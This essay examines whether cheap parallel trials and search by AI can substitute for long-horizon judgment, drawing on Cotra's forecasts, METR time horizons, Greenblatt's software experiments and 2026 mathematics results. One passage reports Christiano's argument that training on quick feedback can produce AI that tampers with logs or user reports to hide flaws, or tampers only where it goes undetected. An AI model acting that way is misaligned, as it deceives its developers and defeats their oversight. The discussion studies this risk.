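# Cheap parallel trial and search as a substitute for long-horizon judgment

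## The question and its terms

Long-horizon judgment, or foresight, is the ability to make good decisions when their results will appear only years later. Search is another way to choose, which involves generating many options, scoring each by trying it, and keeping the best. AI has made some kinds of trial very cheap, especially in software, which raises the question of how far search can replace foresight.

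### One choice, made two ways

Suppose a company needs an irrigation pump that will run for ten years in sandy water, and its engineers have sketched ten designs. The company can ask its most experienced engineer, who remembers which seals failed in sand on earlier jobs, to pick one. It will find out ten years later whether that was a good choice. Or a team can build all ten, run each for two weeks on a test rig with far more sand in the water than any farm has, and keep the pump that wore least.

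Each two-week run is a trial, which is one attempt at an option, carried far enough to give a result that someone can score. The team is doing a search, while the engineer is relying on long-horizon judgment. Feedback delay is the time between making a decision and learning whether it was good, which for the engineer is ten years. The team gets an answer in two weeks because it uses wear on the rig as a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for the distant outcome that matters. The selector is whatever picks the winner among the attempts, here a wear gauge and the rule "keep the least worn". In software the selector is often a test suite, in mathematics it can be a proof checker, and elsewhere it may be a model's score or a person's opinion.

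It would still take ten years to see how long the pumps last, so the team tests them on a rig for two weeks instead. This works only if the pumps that wear least on the rig also last longest on the farm. If most pumps in the field fail because their motors corrode, the test measures the wrong thing, and testing a hundred designs would not help. The team also needed some judgment to draw the ten designs and to decide that sand was the danger to test for.

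In AI measurement, a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An AI that succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled engineer eight hours, such as designing a pump, has a time horizon of eight hours. Only working time counts, so designing the pump is an eight-hour task even if it then takes ten years to see whether the pump lasts.

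People often misread the time horizon as how long an AI can work on its own. METR (2026), the nonprofit evaluator that made the measure well known, warns against this reading, since AIs usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. The estimates also depend heavily on the kind of work, with horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Measurement is getting harder as public models improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

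### Effective horizon length

The question about search and foresight has its roots in a forecast. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Her method was to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, and then to ask when somebody could afford it. For the hypotheses she weighted most heavily, the estimate is a product:

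Training computation = F × H × (K × P^α)

Compute is measured in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. F is the number of FLOP the model uses per "subjective second", a second of thinking at human pace. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. K and α are constants that Cotra fitted to earlier models, and together with P they give the number of data points the model needs to learn from. H is the effective horizon length.

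H is roughly how much thinking or acting each useful piece of training feedback takes. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes the formal definition, which is the average amount of data a model must process before its trainers can tell with a given confidence whether a small change made it better or worse. Cotra explained it more simply in an interview with Daniel Filan (2021), saying that it depends on what counts as one data point. A language model guesses the next word and learns at once whether it was right. A model playing the strategy game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it learns whether it won. A student can spend an hour on a maths problem before checking the back of the book. For evolution, the feedback is whether an animal reproduced, which takes years.

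The number of data points needed depends on the size of the model, and the model has to run for H seconds to produce each one, so doubling H doubles the compute. Cotra considered a model that learns to pick up a new video game as fast as a person does, and assumed that each data point would take an hour of play. With three billion parameters, the formula gives some 65 billion hours of play, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. (Her printed arithmetic has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs, but the total is right for three billion.) With feedback every second instead of every hour, the same formula gives about $60,000.

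For a transformative model the spread is far wider:

| Hypothesis | Median effective horizon | Median training computation | Cotra's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short horizon | about 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| Medium horizon | about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| Long horizon | about 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |

Cotra divided the rest of the probability among three other reference points and a 10% chance that even the largest would fall short. The medians for these three ran from 10^28 FLOP (a human lifetime of learning) to 10^41 FLOP (all of animal evolution). Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. She released the report as a draft, with its estimates "very much in flux".

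She took long horizons seriously because she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Evolution produced that ability by selecting over whole generations, and it might take months or years of a model's experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

Cotra distinguishes long horizons from noise, and the distinction bears directly on search. Suppose someone trains an image classifier but flips a coin each time to decide whether to tell it if it got the picture right. That feedback is noisy, but the trainer can compensate by showing more pictures at once, because no guess depends on the one before. A model learning to make coffee has a long horizon because it must walk to the kitchen, put on the pot, wait and pour before it gets a verdict, even if that verdict is perfectly reliable. Running many copies in parallel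 averages out luck but doesn't make any single verdict arrive sooner. Getting feedback sooner requires a proxy reward for each step in the right direction. Likewise, the pump team can run ten rigs in parallel, but only the proxy cuts the wait for an answer to two weeks.

Cotra listed several ways trainers might shorten H. They can immediately reward behaviour they expect to be useful later, as parents do with homework and tooth-brushing. They can teach short steps of reasoning and string them together. The long-range part of a task may also turn out to be simple enough to learn from a few examples. Her best example was OpenAI's bot for the game Dota 2. A match takes about 20 minutes, but the bot learned to play well with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

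How far cheap trial and search can replace long-horizon judgment depends on whether short-range skill carries over to long-range tasks, and the answer is very sensitive to that assumption. In one toy model, Cotra gave a share q of the training data to the shortest tasks, the same share of what was left to the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes when q is 0.8 and 4.4 years when q is 0.2.

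Cotra's central date fell in the 2050s, which Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges about twenty years too late. The review attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the true figure was nearer 200%. It finds that the horizon guesses added little error because the high and low ones roughly cancelled out.

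The same review also treats the seconds-long horizon as refuted because METR's measurements already show AIs handling tasks that take hours. That inference is shaky. A METR time horizon measures how long the tasks a model can finish take humans, whereas Cotra's H measures how much processing each piece of feedback takes in training. AI Futures Project notes this difference in definitions. A model could reach a time horizon of hours after training mostly on feedback that came every few minutes, which would support the short-horizon view.

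### From training to use

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, retold Cotra's method for lay readers. He estimated that training a model ten times the size of a human brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months per try would cost roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. He found the method useful for bounding when transformative AI might arrive, but thought such AI would probably not come from blind trial and error on long tasks. He thought it more likely that many specialised systems would spread through the economy and that people would eventually combine them to do something as hard as automating science, with no single giant training run.

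That leaves open how such systems would handle work that takes years. Today's models are strongest where feedback is quick, largely for practical reasons. As AI Futures Project points out, a company can have a model predict the next word or solve a small coding problem an enormous number of times, but no data centre can let it practise founding a company a billion times a day. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the same pattern in METR's latest results, where models are weaker on tasks that call for judgment than on coding.

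If AIs were strong only where feedback is quick, could they still use many quick attempts to do work that people do with foresight?

The trials in Cotra's formula happen during training and are meant to produce a model that has learned to see far ahead. The trials in this question, like the pump team's, happen in use. The team's trials only need to find a good pump, even if no one learns more about pumps in general. An AI that never acquired foresight, because that would have taken too much training, might still find the good pump by testing all ten.

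Search is also easy to confuse with splitting a long task into short ones. Karnofsky's example of splitting is a model that has learned to write a good next sentence and might produce a whole essay by doing that repeatedly. He considered it a crucial uncertainty whether the hardest tasks can be split this way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the extreme case, in which automating every one-second task would automate the whole economy. It judged this absurd because each fragment needs context from the others, and when the whole fails it is hard to tell which fragment was to blame. Search avoids some of this trouble, because the team tests finished pumps and can discard a bad one without knowing which part failed. But the team needs finished pumps to test, and somebody has to pay for ten of them. In practice the two methods are used together, with an AI splitting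 a project into pieces and making many attempts at each. The problems Epoch AI describes then return wherever a piece passes its own test but makes the whole fail.

There are three competing views on whether cheap parallel trials can substitute for long-horizon judgment. The first is that they can, because an AI that can make thousands of attempts, and has a sound way to pick among them, does not need to know in advance which will work. The second is that the value of each trial depends on judgment, since somebody must still decide what to try, what to measure and how to interpret the result. The third is that slow and irreversible trials limit what this approach can do, because some outcomes take years to appear however cheap the labour is, and some failures make a second attempt impossible.

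No single text seems to state the whole argument for search. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* comes closest. It explains how AIs get through very large software engineering (SWE) projects by checking their work against tests, but limits the claim to software that is easy and cheap to check. The general argument, which also covers science and business, has to be assembled from several authors, most of whom were writing about something narrower.

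## The case that cheap trials can replace foresight

### The argument in four steps

The pump company asks its most experienced engineer to choose because it cannot afford to build all ten designs and run them for ten years. If building and testing a pump cost almost nothing, and the test gave an answer worth trusting, the engineer's opinion would matter much less. The case for search generalises this, and at its strongest it has four steps:

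1. People need foresight only because they cannot afford to try every option.
2. Where they can try the options, results choose better than forecasts do.
3. AI labour cuts the cost of making an attempt and the cost of checking it.
4. Quick checks let people or AIs find a mistake and repair it, so no single choice has to be right.

If all four conditions hold, an AI with mediocre judgment and a thousand attempts can match an expert who gets one, even if the AI doesn't know why its best attempt worked.

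Forecasts often miss, even over short periods and when well-placed people make them. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, reports that the predictions its author published on 14 January 2026 for AI progress that year already seemed much too conservative on software engineering about a month later. But a trial result is better than a forecast only if the trial measures the outcome that matters. Judging ten years on a farm from two weeks on a test rig is still a kind of forecast. Replacing forecasts with trials is therefore safest where a trial gives the real outcome, such as whether a program runs or crashes, and less safe where it gives a proxy.

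### Where the idea comes from

The economist Richard Nelson made this argument in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961). He noted that early estimates of a new design's cost and performance are poor but improve quickly once engineers start building. He concluded that it is often worth starting several rival designs and dropping all but one once the estimates firm up. More designs are worth starting when the early work is cheaper, when engineers learn more from it, and when the designs differ more from one another.

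A made-up case shows how cheaper trials reduce the value of foresight. Suppose each candidate design for an engine is equally likely to cost $60 million or $140 million to finish, and only a prototype reveals which. Picking one blind costs $100 million on average. If prototypes cost $5 million each, the best plan is to build three or four, which lowers the expected total cost, including prototypes, to $85 million. An engineer who could identify the cheapest of four designs from the drawings alone would lower it to $65 million, so that foresight is worth $20 million. If prototypes cost $500,000 each, the best plan is to build seven, for an expected total of about $64 million. An engineer who could read all seven drawings perfectly would then save only another $3.5 million.

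This calculation illustrates the first step of the argument, and it favors search by assuming that each design turns out well or badly independently of the others and that a prototype reveals the true cost. If all seven designs share a flaw, or the prototypes give misleading costs, the engineer is worth a good deal more than $3.5 million.

The idea that quick repair can replace getting it right the first time has a different source, the political scientist Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). It describes how, when nobody can work out all the consequences of a policy, officials compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, adopt one, see what happens and adjust. Small steps resemble earlier steps, so officials have some idea what to expect, and they can usually undo a mistake before it does much harm. Lindblom thought this was a sensible method,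 not a failure to plan, but he admitted that officials may never consider an excellent policy because no chain of small steps leads to it.

The most general claim comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) that every real gain in knowledge results from a process like natural selection. The process needs a source of variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. By "blind" he meant that the variations are produced without advance knowledge of which will succeed. Campbell thought foresight was itself a shortcut built by earlier blind search. A person who thinks before acting is trying out options mentally and judging them by knowledge gained from past trials.

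If Campbell is right, the pump engineer's memory of which seals failed in sand is a record of old trials, and the test rig replaces that record with new ones. This supports the case for search, because it means trials could in principle supply everything foresight contains. But the engineer's memory came from pumps that ran for years on real farms, and a fortnight on the rig will never reveal some of the failures they had, such as a motor that corrodes in its sixth year.

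None of the three had thousands of attempts in mind. Nelson was thinking of a handful of prototypes, and Lindblom's officials try one thing at a time. Cheap AI labour could turn their advice for hard cases into a general method.

### Software that an AI can check for itself

The best evidence that AIs can make attempts cheaply and fix their own mistakes comes from programming. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the fullest account in April 2026. He looked at software tasks for which good tests are easy to write and cheap to run, especially tasks that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

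Greenblatt wrote a scaffold, a program that assigns work to many copies of a model and keeps them going, and ran it on two software projects. He estimated that each project would take people 3 to 30 person-years. On each, the AIs seemed to complete 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result beat or nearly beat a large piece of commercial software in some respects, though it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. Both had low-quality code.

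The AI first writes a test suite or a set of benchmarks for the program it has to build. It then changes the program, runs the tests, fixes what failed, and repeats this until the budget runs out. Because the trials are serial, the AI can learn from each one before starting the next. A bad decision usually shows up as a failing test, and the AI can try again. Mistakes in the tests themselves are more dangerous. Greenblatt's remedy is to have several AIs write tests separately, or to have the AI keep improving the tests as it works.

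An AI that always notices its mistakes and recovers from them can, in principle, finish tasks of any length. Greenblatt thinks AIs have come close enough to this on easily checked software tasks that each doubling of their time horizon there now comes faster than the last.

Greenblatt's central estimate is that the 50% time horizon on such tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks. He had expected a factor of about four, and he thinks a factor well over 100 is plausible. According to the newsletter *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he used, at about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours because the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. Twenty times 14.5 hours is 290 hours, or roughly seven working weeks. Greenblatt himself estimated a horizon of anywhere from a month to several years as of March 2026, on a budget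 similar to what people would cost for the same work. He thought the horizon at 90% success was much shorter.

A gap of this size between kinds of work is not unusual. METR gives Claude 4.5 Sonnet a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. What makes Greenblatt's gap interesting is his explanation for it. Easy checking helps twice: developers can train a model on such tasks more easily, and the model can check its own work while it does them. Only the second is search in use. To tell the two apart, he compares three kinds of task:

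- tasks the AI can check for itself as it works
- tasks that developers can score in training but the AI cannot check for itself
- tasks that are hard for anyone to check

He thinks performance drops much more from the first kind to the second than from the second to the third. If training explained most of the advantage, the AIs should do nearly as well on the second kind as on the first. This is one researcher's impression, not a measurement, but it is about the most direct evidence available that most of the advantage comes from the checking loop.

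Greenblatt also describes a more direct trade of effort for judgment. He thinks AIs have "quite bad" taste in many domains, meaning the instinct for a good call when the answer isn't obvious, and that their taste is improving much more slowly than their other abilities. On small research projects that would take a person a day to a few weeks, he often compensated by having the AIs do everything much more thoroughly. For example, an AI that can't tell which of six experiments matters can run all six. Most of the extra work has little value, but it is inexpensive and ensures that the valuable part gets done.

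This worked only up to a point, as poor judgment was still the biggest obstacle on those projects. Greenblatt spent an hour or two at the start writing guidance on what to pursue and which metrics to use, and had to remind the AIs of their priorities and push them to keep going. A little foresight still seems to be as useful as a lot of extra labour. He expects 15 minutes of human advice a day to help a great deal, because the AIs make mistakes that are obvious to someone who barely knows the project.

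The loop also helped him much less on a hard problem in AI research, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. The AIs made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments.

Another reader of his post had a different objection, about a compiler that Greenblatt had cited as a success. Claude had written the compiler, which translates programs into instructions a machine can run, almost entirely on its own. The reader said it handled only the easier parts of the job and was over 100,000 times slower than an ordinary compiler. That figure may not be right, but tests for correct output cannot reveal that a program is slow.

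Greenblatt makes the purest case for search in his most extreme thought experiment. He imagines AIs that do easily checked software tasks a trillion times faster and cheaper than people but are no better than today's AIs at anything else. He thinks they would still speed up AI research enormously, probably through methods quite unlike today's, such as running vast numbers of tiny experiments. But most of today's valuable experiments are not tiny, and he grants that using expensive computing as skillfully as the best researchers do would take taste that matches theirs.

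### A giant team whose members each stay a week

One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted that his 20-fold gap meant what it seemed to mean, and proposed a different measure for cases where the AI can spend freely. This "decomposed" horizon is the smallest T for which an unlimited number of people could finish the project if each worked on it for only T hours.

On that measure, the commenter argued, many of Greenblatt's projects are much shorter than they look. Suppose the job is to rebuild an existing program, with the original available for reference and a test suite already written. A newcomer can pick one failing test, run the original to see what should happen, write that piece, and use the other tests to check that nothing else broke. A person with a few days could make steady progress this way and then hand over to someone else. Finding security holes is even easier to split up,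 because different people can look in different places and then focus on the promising leads. The commenter guessed that a task with an ordinary horizon of months or a year has a decomposed horizon of a few days or a week.

The commenter predicts that a giant human team would fail by making a huge number of mistakes in anything the tests did not cover and by writing code that is hard to maintain. AIs that rebuild software fail in roughly the same way.

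If the commenter is right, the AIs did well partly because the work was easy to divide, and their success is weaker evidence about work that is not. A rough way to sort tasks is to ask whether a capable stranger could take over at any moment and carry on smoothly after reading the notes. A stranger could do this when rebuilding a program, but probably not when running a long negotiation or working out why a product keeps failing, because so much of what matters is in one person's head.

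Greenblatt mostly agreed. He accepted that the decomposed horizon might be a few days, and said that his scaffold mostly just splits tasks up. He tightened the definition by capping total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally need, since the measure becomes meaningless with unlimited labour. But he was more hopeful about the implications, concluding that AIs able to match a team whose members each stay a week could speed up AI research a great deal, far more than AIs with an ordinary one-week horizon. AIs may also suit this way of working better than people do, since they can leave notes for one another and absorb a project's written records very quickly.

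The two ended up close together, but it was still unclear how much labour is lost when work passes through so many hands. The commenter thought the loss might be fairly small for the software projects.

The decomposed horizon measures splitting rather than search, but tests make it possible to combine the two. Each small change is a trial, and changes that fail the test suite are discarded. Many workers can therefore make progress towards a working program even if none of them understands the whole. This only works if somebody has described the working program well enough to test for it.

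### How much long-range planning is worth

The case for replacing foresight with search is stronger if foresight has little value to begin with. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue something close to this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They discuss whether an AI that makes long-term plans could overpower humanity, but their core argument applies to planning in general. They expect a better mind's advantage over a simple rule of thumb to shrink as the planning horizon grows, because the world is too noisy and contains too many unpredictable people.

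They take weather forecasting as their model. An elaborate computer simulation easily beats a simple rule for a forecast some days ahead. Further out, every method's forecast approaches the historical average, and the simulation loses its advantage. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that fall between "clocklike" ones, which a rule of thumb can answer, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer.

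Barak and Edelman also cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2, but the chief executives earned roughly three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that the jobs with the longest horizons do not reward raw mental power the most. They predict that an AI engineer will be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

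The same essay has a simpler calculation that applies more directly to search. Suppose a learner gets a reward only at the end of a long chain of actions, and each action has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. A 10-step plan then succeeds about 60% of the time and a 100-step plan about 0.6%, so with the longer plan the learner almost never sees a success to learn from. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, could get around this because it could return to an earlier position in a game and try another move. A programmer can do much the same, without having to get every step right the first time, if tests expose a dead end when it happens and the old version of the code is still available.

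Barak and Edelman acknowledge that many short tasks have long consequences. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers have good measures of load-bearing that they can apply before construction. An AI trained against such measures may learn to exploit them, which Barak and Edelman consider a manageable problem.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in his reply that AIs would probably have their biggest advantage in short, well-defined decisions, and that people should take advantage of checking being easier than producing. He thought the inference from the Swedish data was the weakest part of the essay. He argued that chief executives are quite clever, if not the very cleverest, that running a company also takes experience and several abilities that correlate only modestly with test scores, and that boards do not choose perfectly. He thought the high pay, if anything,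 suggested that ability at the top matters a lot.

Christiano's main objection was that selecting on quick results can produce an AI that cares about the long run. Suppose trainers want an AI to write code for a business. They could judge the code by reading it, or they could run it and see how it performs and what users say in the first hour. Running it is a much better test, but it favours code that hides its problems, for example by tampering with the logs or user reports, as well as code that works. If the trainers notice the tampering weeks later and train against it, they may get an AI that does not tamper, or one that tampers only in ways nobody will catch later. The second AI cares about the long run, though the trainers only wanted a short task done. He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that there was a 40% chance of a significant problem of this kind if developers kept to roughly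 the same methods.

That reply was about the risk of losing control of AI, but it also counts against the fourth step of the case for search. A quick check finds only the mistakes that show up quickly. When slower ones appear, the natural response is to lengthen the check, which brings back the feedback delay that search was meant to avoid.

Another reader disputed the weather analogy itself, arguing that weather always returns to an average but wealth and technology can keep growing for centuries, so an early advantage may compound rather than fade as a weather forecast's does. Barak answered that simple rules predict such trends well and that the rest of the future is mostly noise. This seems right for forecasting the trend, but it is less convincing for someone who has to choose which technology to back, since they can't tell from the trend which companies will be part of it.

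In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. They chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the topics where expertise hadn't helped at short range.

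Long-range judgment is useful in some fields and of very little use in others, and how well experts answer short-range questions is a clue to which fields are which. This claim is weaker than Barak and Edelman's and probably the one to rely on, though a good decision takes more than a good forecast.

Even if Barak and Edelman are entirely right that noise defeats long-range planning, it does not follow that search can replace it, because the same noise makes short-term proxies less reliable. If nobody can predict which of ten business strategies will succeed over a decade, a month's trial of each will not reveal it either. Search still allows a change of course, as Lindblom argued, but that helps only when early results are informative and changing course is still possible.

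### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest example of this working, because a trial can give the real outcome. A proof is right or wrong as soon as someone writes it, and a computer can often check whether it is right.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that most of the problems got a single prompt. OpenAI estimated that each result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). If the failures took as long as the successes and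 OpenAI left them out of its estimate, the total was nearer 32 hours per result, which is still far less than the months or years a mathematician can spend on one problem.

Around the start of August, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, took the $2,000 as a ceiling for each problem and pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. Ten successes in ten attempts would suggest a model that can solve nearly anything, while ten in a thousand would suggest a search through many problems for the few it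 can solve. The October release is valuable because it gives the number of attempts for its own set of problems, and its success rate looks like that of a search.

OpenAI mostly made one attempt at each of many problems, whereas best-of-N usually means many attempts at one problem. Mathematicians normally need foresight to choose a problem that is hard enough to matter and easy enough to solve. Making that choice is a large part of a research career, and a doctoral student who chooses badly can lose years. OpenAI could make thousands of attempts at a few hours each, so nobody had to know in advance which 9% would be solved.

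The selector was strong but not uniform. About 45% of the papers came with proof code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics. The rest depend on human readers, who are slower and whose labour is scarce. OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors, and within a day of releasing the manuscripts it withdrew three because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

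The model did have ideas of its own. Combining known steps at random doesn't solve a problem that has been stuck for a decade, and after the single prompt the model explored without a person's help. But people had chosen the problems, and a proof checker can't judge whether a theorem is worth proving. People also had to decide what counted as a finding in Anthropic's separate work on weaknesses in cryptography, which cost about $100,000 in tokens and where Willison noticed a human prompt that included the line "we are not looking for low hanging fruit".

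Elliptic curves show a more limited use of search. Number theorists study the points on these curves, which have equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A curve's rank is, roughly, the number of independent points of infinite order needed, along with a finite set of other points, to generate all the rest. Most curves people encounter have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

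This is close to an ideal problem for trial and search. There are endless curves to try, and once a searcher has found 32 points, a computer can quickly confirm that they lie on the curve and are independent. AI labour took the record three steps further, but the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered twenty years earlier, in 2006. Elkies looked for a family of curves in which nearly every member already has a high rank, then sifted the family for members with even higher rank. Without that idea, a searcher would test curves more or less at random, and even enormous amounts of labour would rarely turn up anything remarkable.

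The October manuscripts show that a model can supply the arguments itself when the question has already been posed and success is easy to recognise. The rank records show how much a search can depend on the choice of where to look. Number theorists would most like to know whether ranks have an upper limit. That question is still open, and no list of record-breaking curves, however long, can settle it.

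## The case that judgment sets the value of each trial

People who doubt that search can replace foresight think most searches are like the hunt for high-rank elliptic curves, which relied on an old idea about where to look. They see search and judgment as complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. The pump engineer's advice would then be worth more to a company that can test a thousand pumps than to one that can test ten, because good advice improves every test.

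### What people still have to decide

A pump with 20 yes-or-no design choices can take about a million forms, and one with 40 can take about a trillion. A team testing a million pumps a day would need some 3,000 years to get through the trillion. If tests became a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would cover only ten more choices, since each one doubles the number of forms. The team also can't settle the choices separately if they interact, as when a seal lasts with one shaft and leaks with another. *Strategy Making in Novel and Complex Worlds* (Gavetti, Levinthal and Rivkin, 2005) describes business strategy as this kind of problem. It cites Rivkin's result that finding the best strategy becomes NP-complete once enough choices interact, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always works. The team will never test most of the possible pumps, so it has to rule them out some other way.

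Someone must also choose what to measure. The essay *Search versus design* describes search as engineering that begins when people specify an objective function, a rule that scores every candidate. In *Mental Representation and the Discovery of New Strategies*, Csaszar and Levinthal (2016) give the example of car makers. A manager who thinks about safety and mileage will make different cars from one who thinks about speed and style, and testing more designs will not help a manager who has chosen the wrong pair. If 20 features of a business matter and a manager can consider only two at a time, there are 190 pairs to choose from.

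Interpreting results also takes judgment. Suppose one idea in a hundred is good, and a test passes every good idea but also 5% of the bad ones. A hundred experiments then give about six passes, of which one is real. Ten thousand experiments give about 600 passes, of which 100 are real, so the proportion of real passes is no better. Repeating the test can weed out ideas that passed by luck, but not ideas that passed because the test itself is misleading, and it takes some understanding of the subject to suspect that.

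Finally, someone has to decide when to stop or change direction. A team whose ideas work 1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of getting nothing from a hundred tries, so a long run of failures does not show that it is looking in the wrong place. Success can mislead too, because a team that always builds on its latest improvement may never reach the best option, which is Lindblom's problem with small steps. *The value of moderate obsession* reports a simulation in which firms in this position did best when they combined small improvements with a moderate commitment to a preferred direction. The simulation can't show how much commitment is moderate for a real team.

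### Judgment as a multiplier

Researchers call this kind of judgment taste. If a lab can afford 100 experiments and 1% of its ideas work, it can expect one success. If someone with better taste picks the experiments and 2% work, it can expect two. The lab would have to run 200 experiments at the old rate to do as well, so in this simple case doubling the hit rate is worth as much as doubling the budget.

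| Experiments | Hit rate | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 87% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | almost certain |
| 10,000 | 2% | 200 | almost certain |

An improvement in taste that adds one success to a hundred experiments adds a hundred successes to ten thousand. This is the core of the argument that cheap trials make taste more valuable.

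How much money good judgment saves depends on what the lab does when trials get cheaper. If each experiment costs $100,000, a hundred cost $10 million, and a researcher whose judgment doubles the hit rate saves the lab the $10 million it would have spent on another hundred. If the price falls to $100 and the lab still runs only a hundred experiments, the same judgment saves it $10,000, which may be less than the researcher's fee. But if the lab keeps spending $10 million, it can run 100,000 experiments, and the judgment is again worth $10 million. Cheaper trials therefore reduce the value of judgment only when labs spend less on trials in total.

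In the engine example, cheaper prototypes cut the value of foresight from $20 million to $3.5 million because the company wanted only one engine and had no use for more successes once it had a good one. An AI company wants as many improvements as it can find, and will probably spend whatever it saves on further experiments.

The multiplication fails in other cases too. If a lab needs only one success and can run 10,000 experiments, it is practically certain to succeed at either hit rate. If there are few enough options to try them all, like ten pumps on ten rigs, it doesn't matter who chooses the order. The calculation also assumes that the ten-thousandth idea is as promising as the first. If the lab tries its best ideas first, later experiments will succeed less often, so the extra experiments will produce fewer successes than the table shows.

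### Ten times as many small experiments

AI researchers have argued about whether ten times as many small experiments would speed up machine learning. In an exchange around the start of 2025, the sceptical side held that progress comes from picking the right trick and applying it to a large enough model. The wrong trick can ruin a training run that costs millions of dollars. Small experiments are a poor guide to which trick to pick, because tricks that help small models often fail in large ones, and some that help large models do nothing in small ones.

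Tricks can also conflict. One may need the model's internal data in a particular form, while another gets its speed from always keeping the data in a different form. The lab then has to drop one or find a clever way to reconcile them, which takes someone who understands the whole system. The sceptics added that AI companies were already using all their computing power around the clock, and that such rich companies would have hired more engineers if engineers' time had been the bottleneck. They guessed that AI short of human level would at most double the speed of research.

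The other side replied that engineering is most of the labour in AI research. They argued that many people have reasonable taste and that fast execution matters about as much or more, which is why AI companies seem to want good engineers about as much as research scientists. Fast engineers can also make each experiment use less computing, which eases the shortage the sceptics pointed to. And no company can hire people who work ten times as fast, day and night, for almost nothing. One rough estimate was that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, would cost about $400,000 a year if each worked a quarter of the time, comparable to one salary at an AI company.

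The two sides were partly answering different questions. The optimists claimed that AI could do as much for research labour as making every employee ten times faster, but they accepted that a shortage of computing might stop progress from speeding up nearly that much. The sceptics then narrowed their objection, arguing only that AI could not speed up senior researchers' decisions about which ideas deserve a large run.

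How much that matters depends on how long those decisions take. If the work happens in sequence and everything except the decisions becomes ten times faster, research speeds up about twofold when the decisions originally took 45% of the time, and a little over fivefold when they took 10%. Neither side had measured what share of the time they took. The sceptics also said that no language model had ever produced an innovation. Mathematical results from 2026 have since disproved this, but the sceptics' point about scale does not depend on it.

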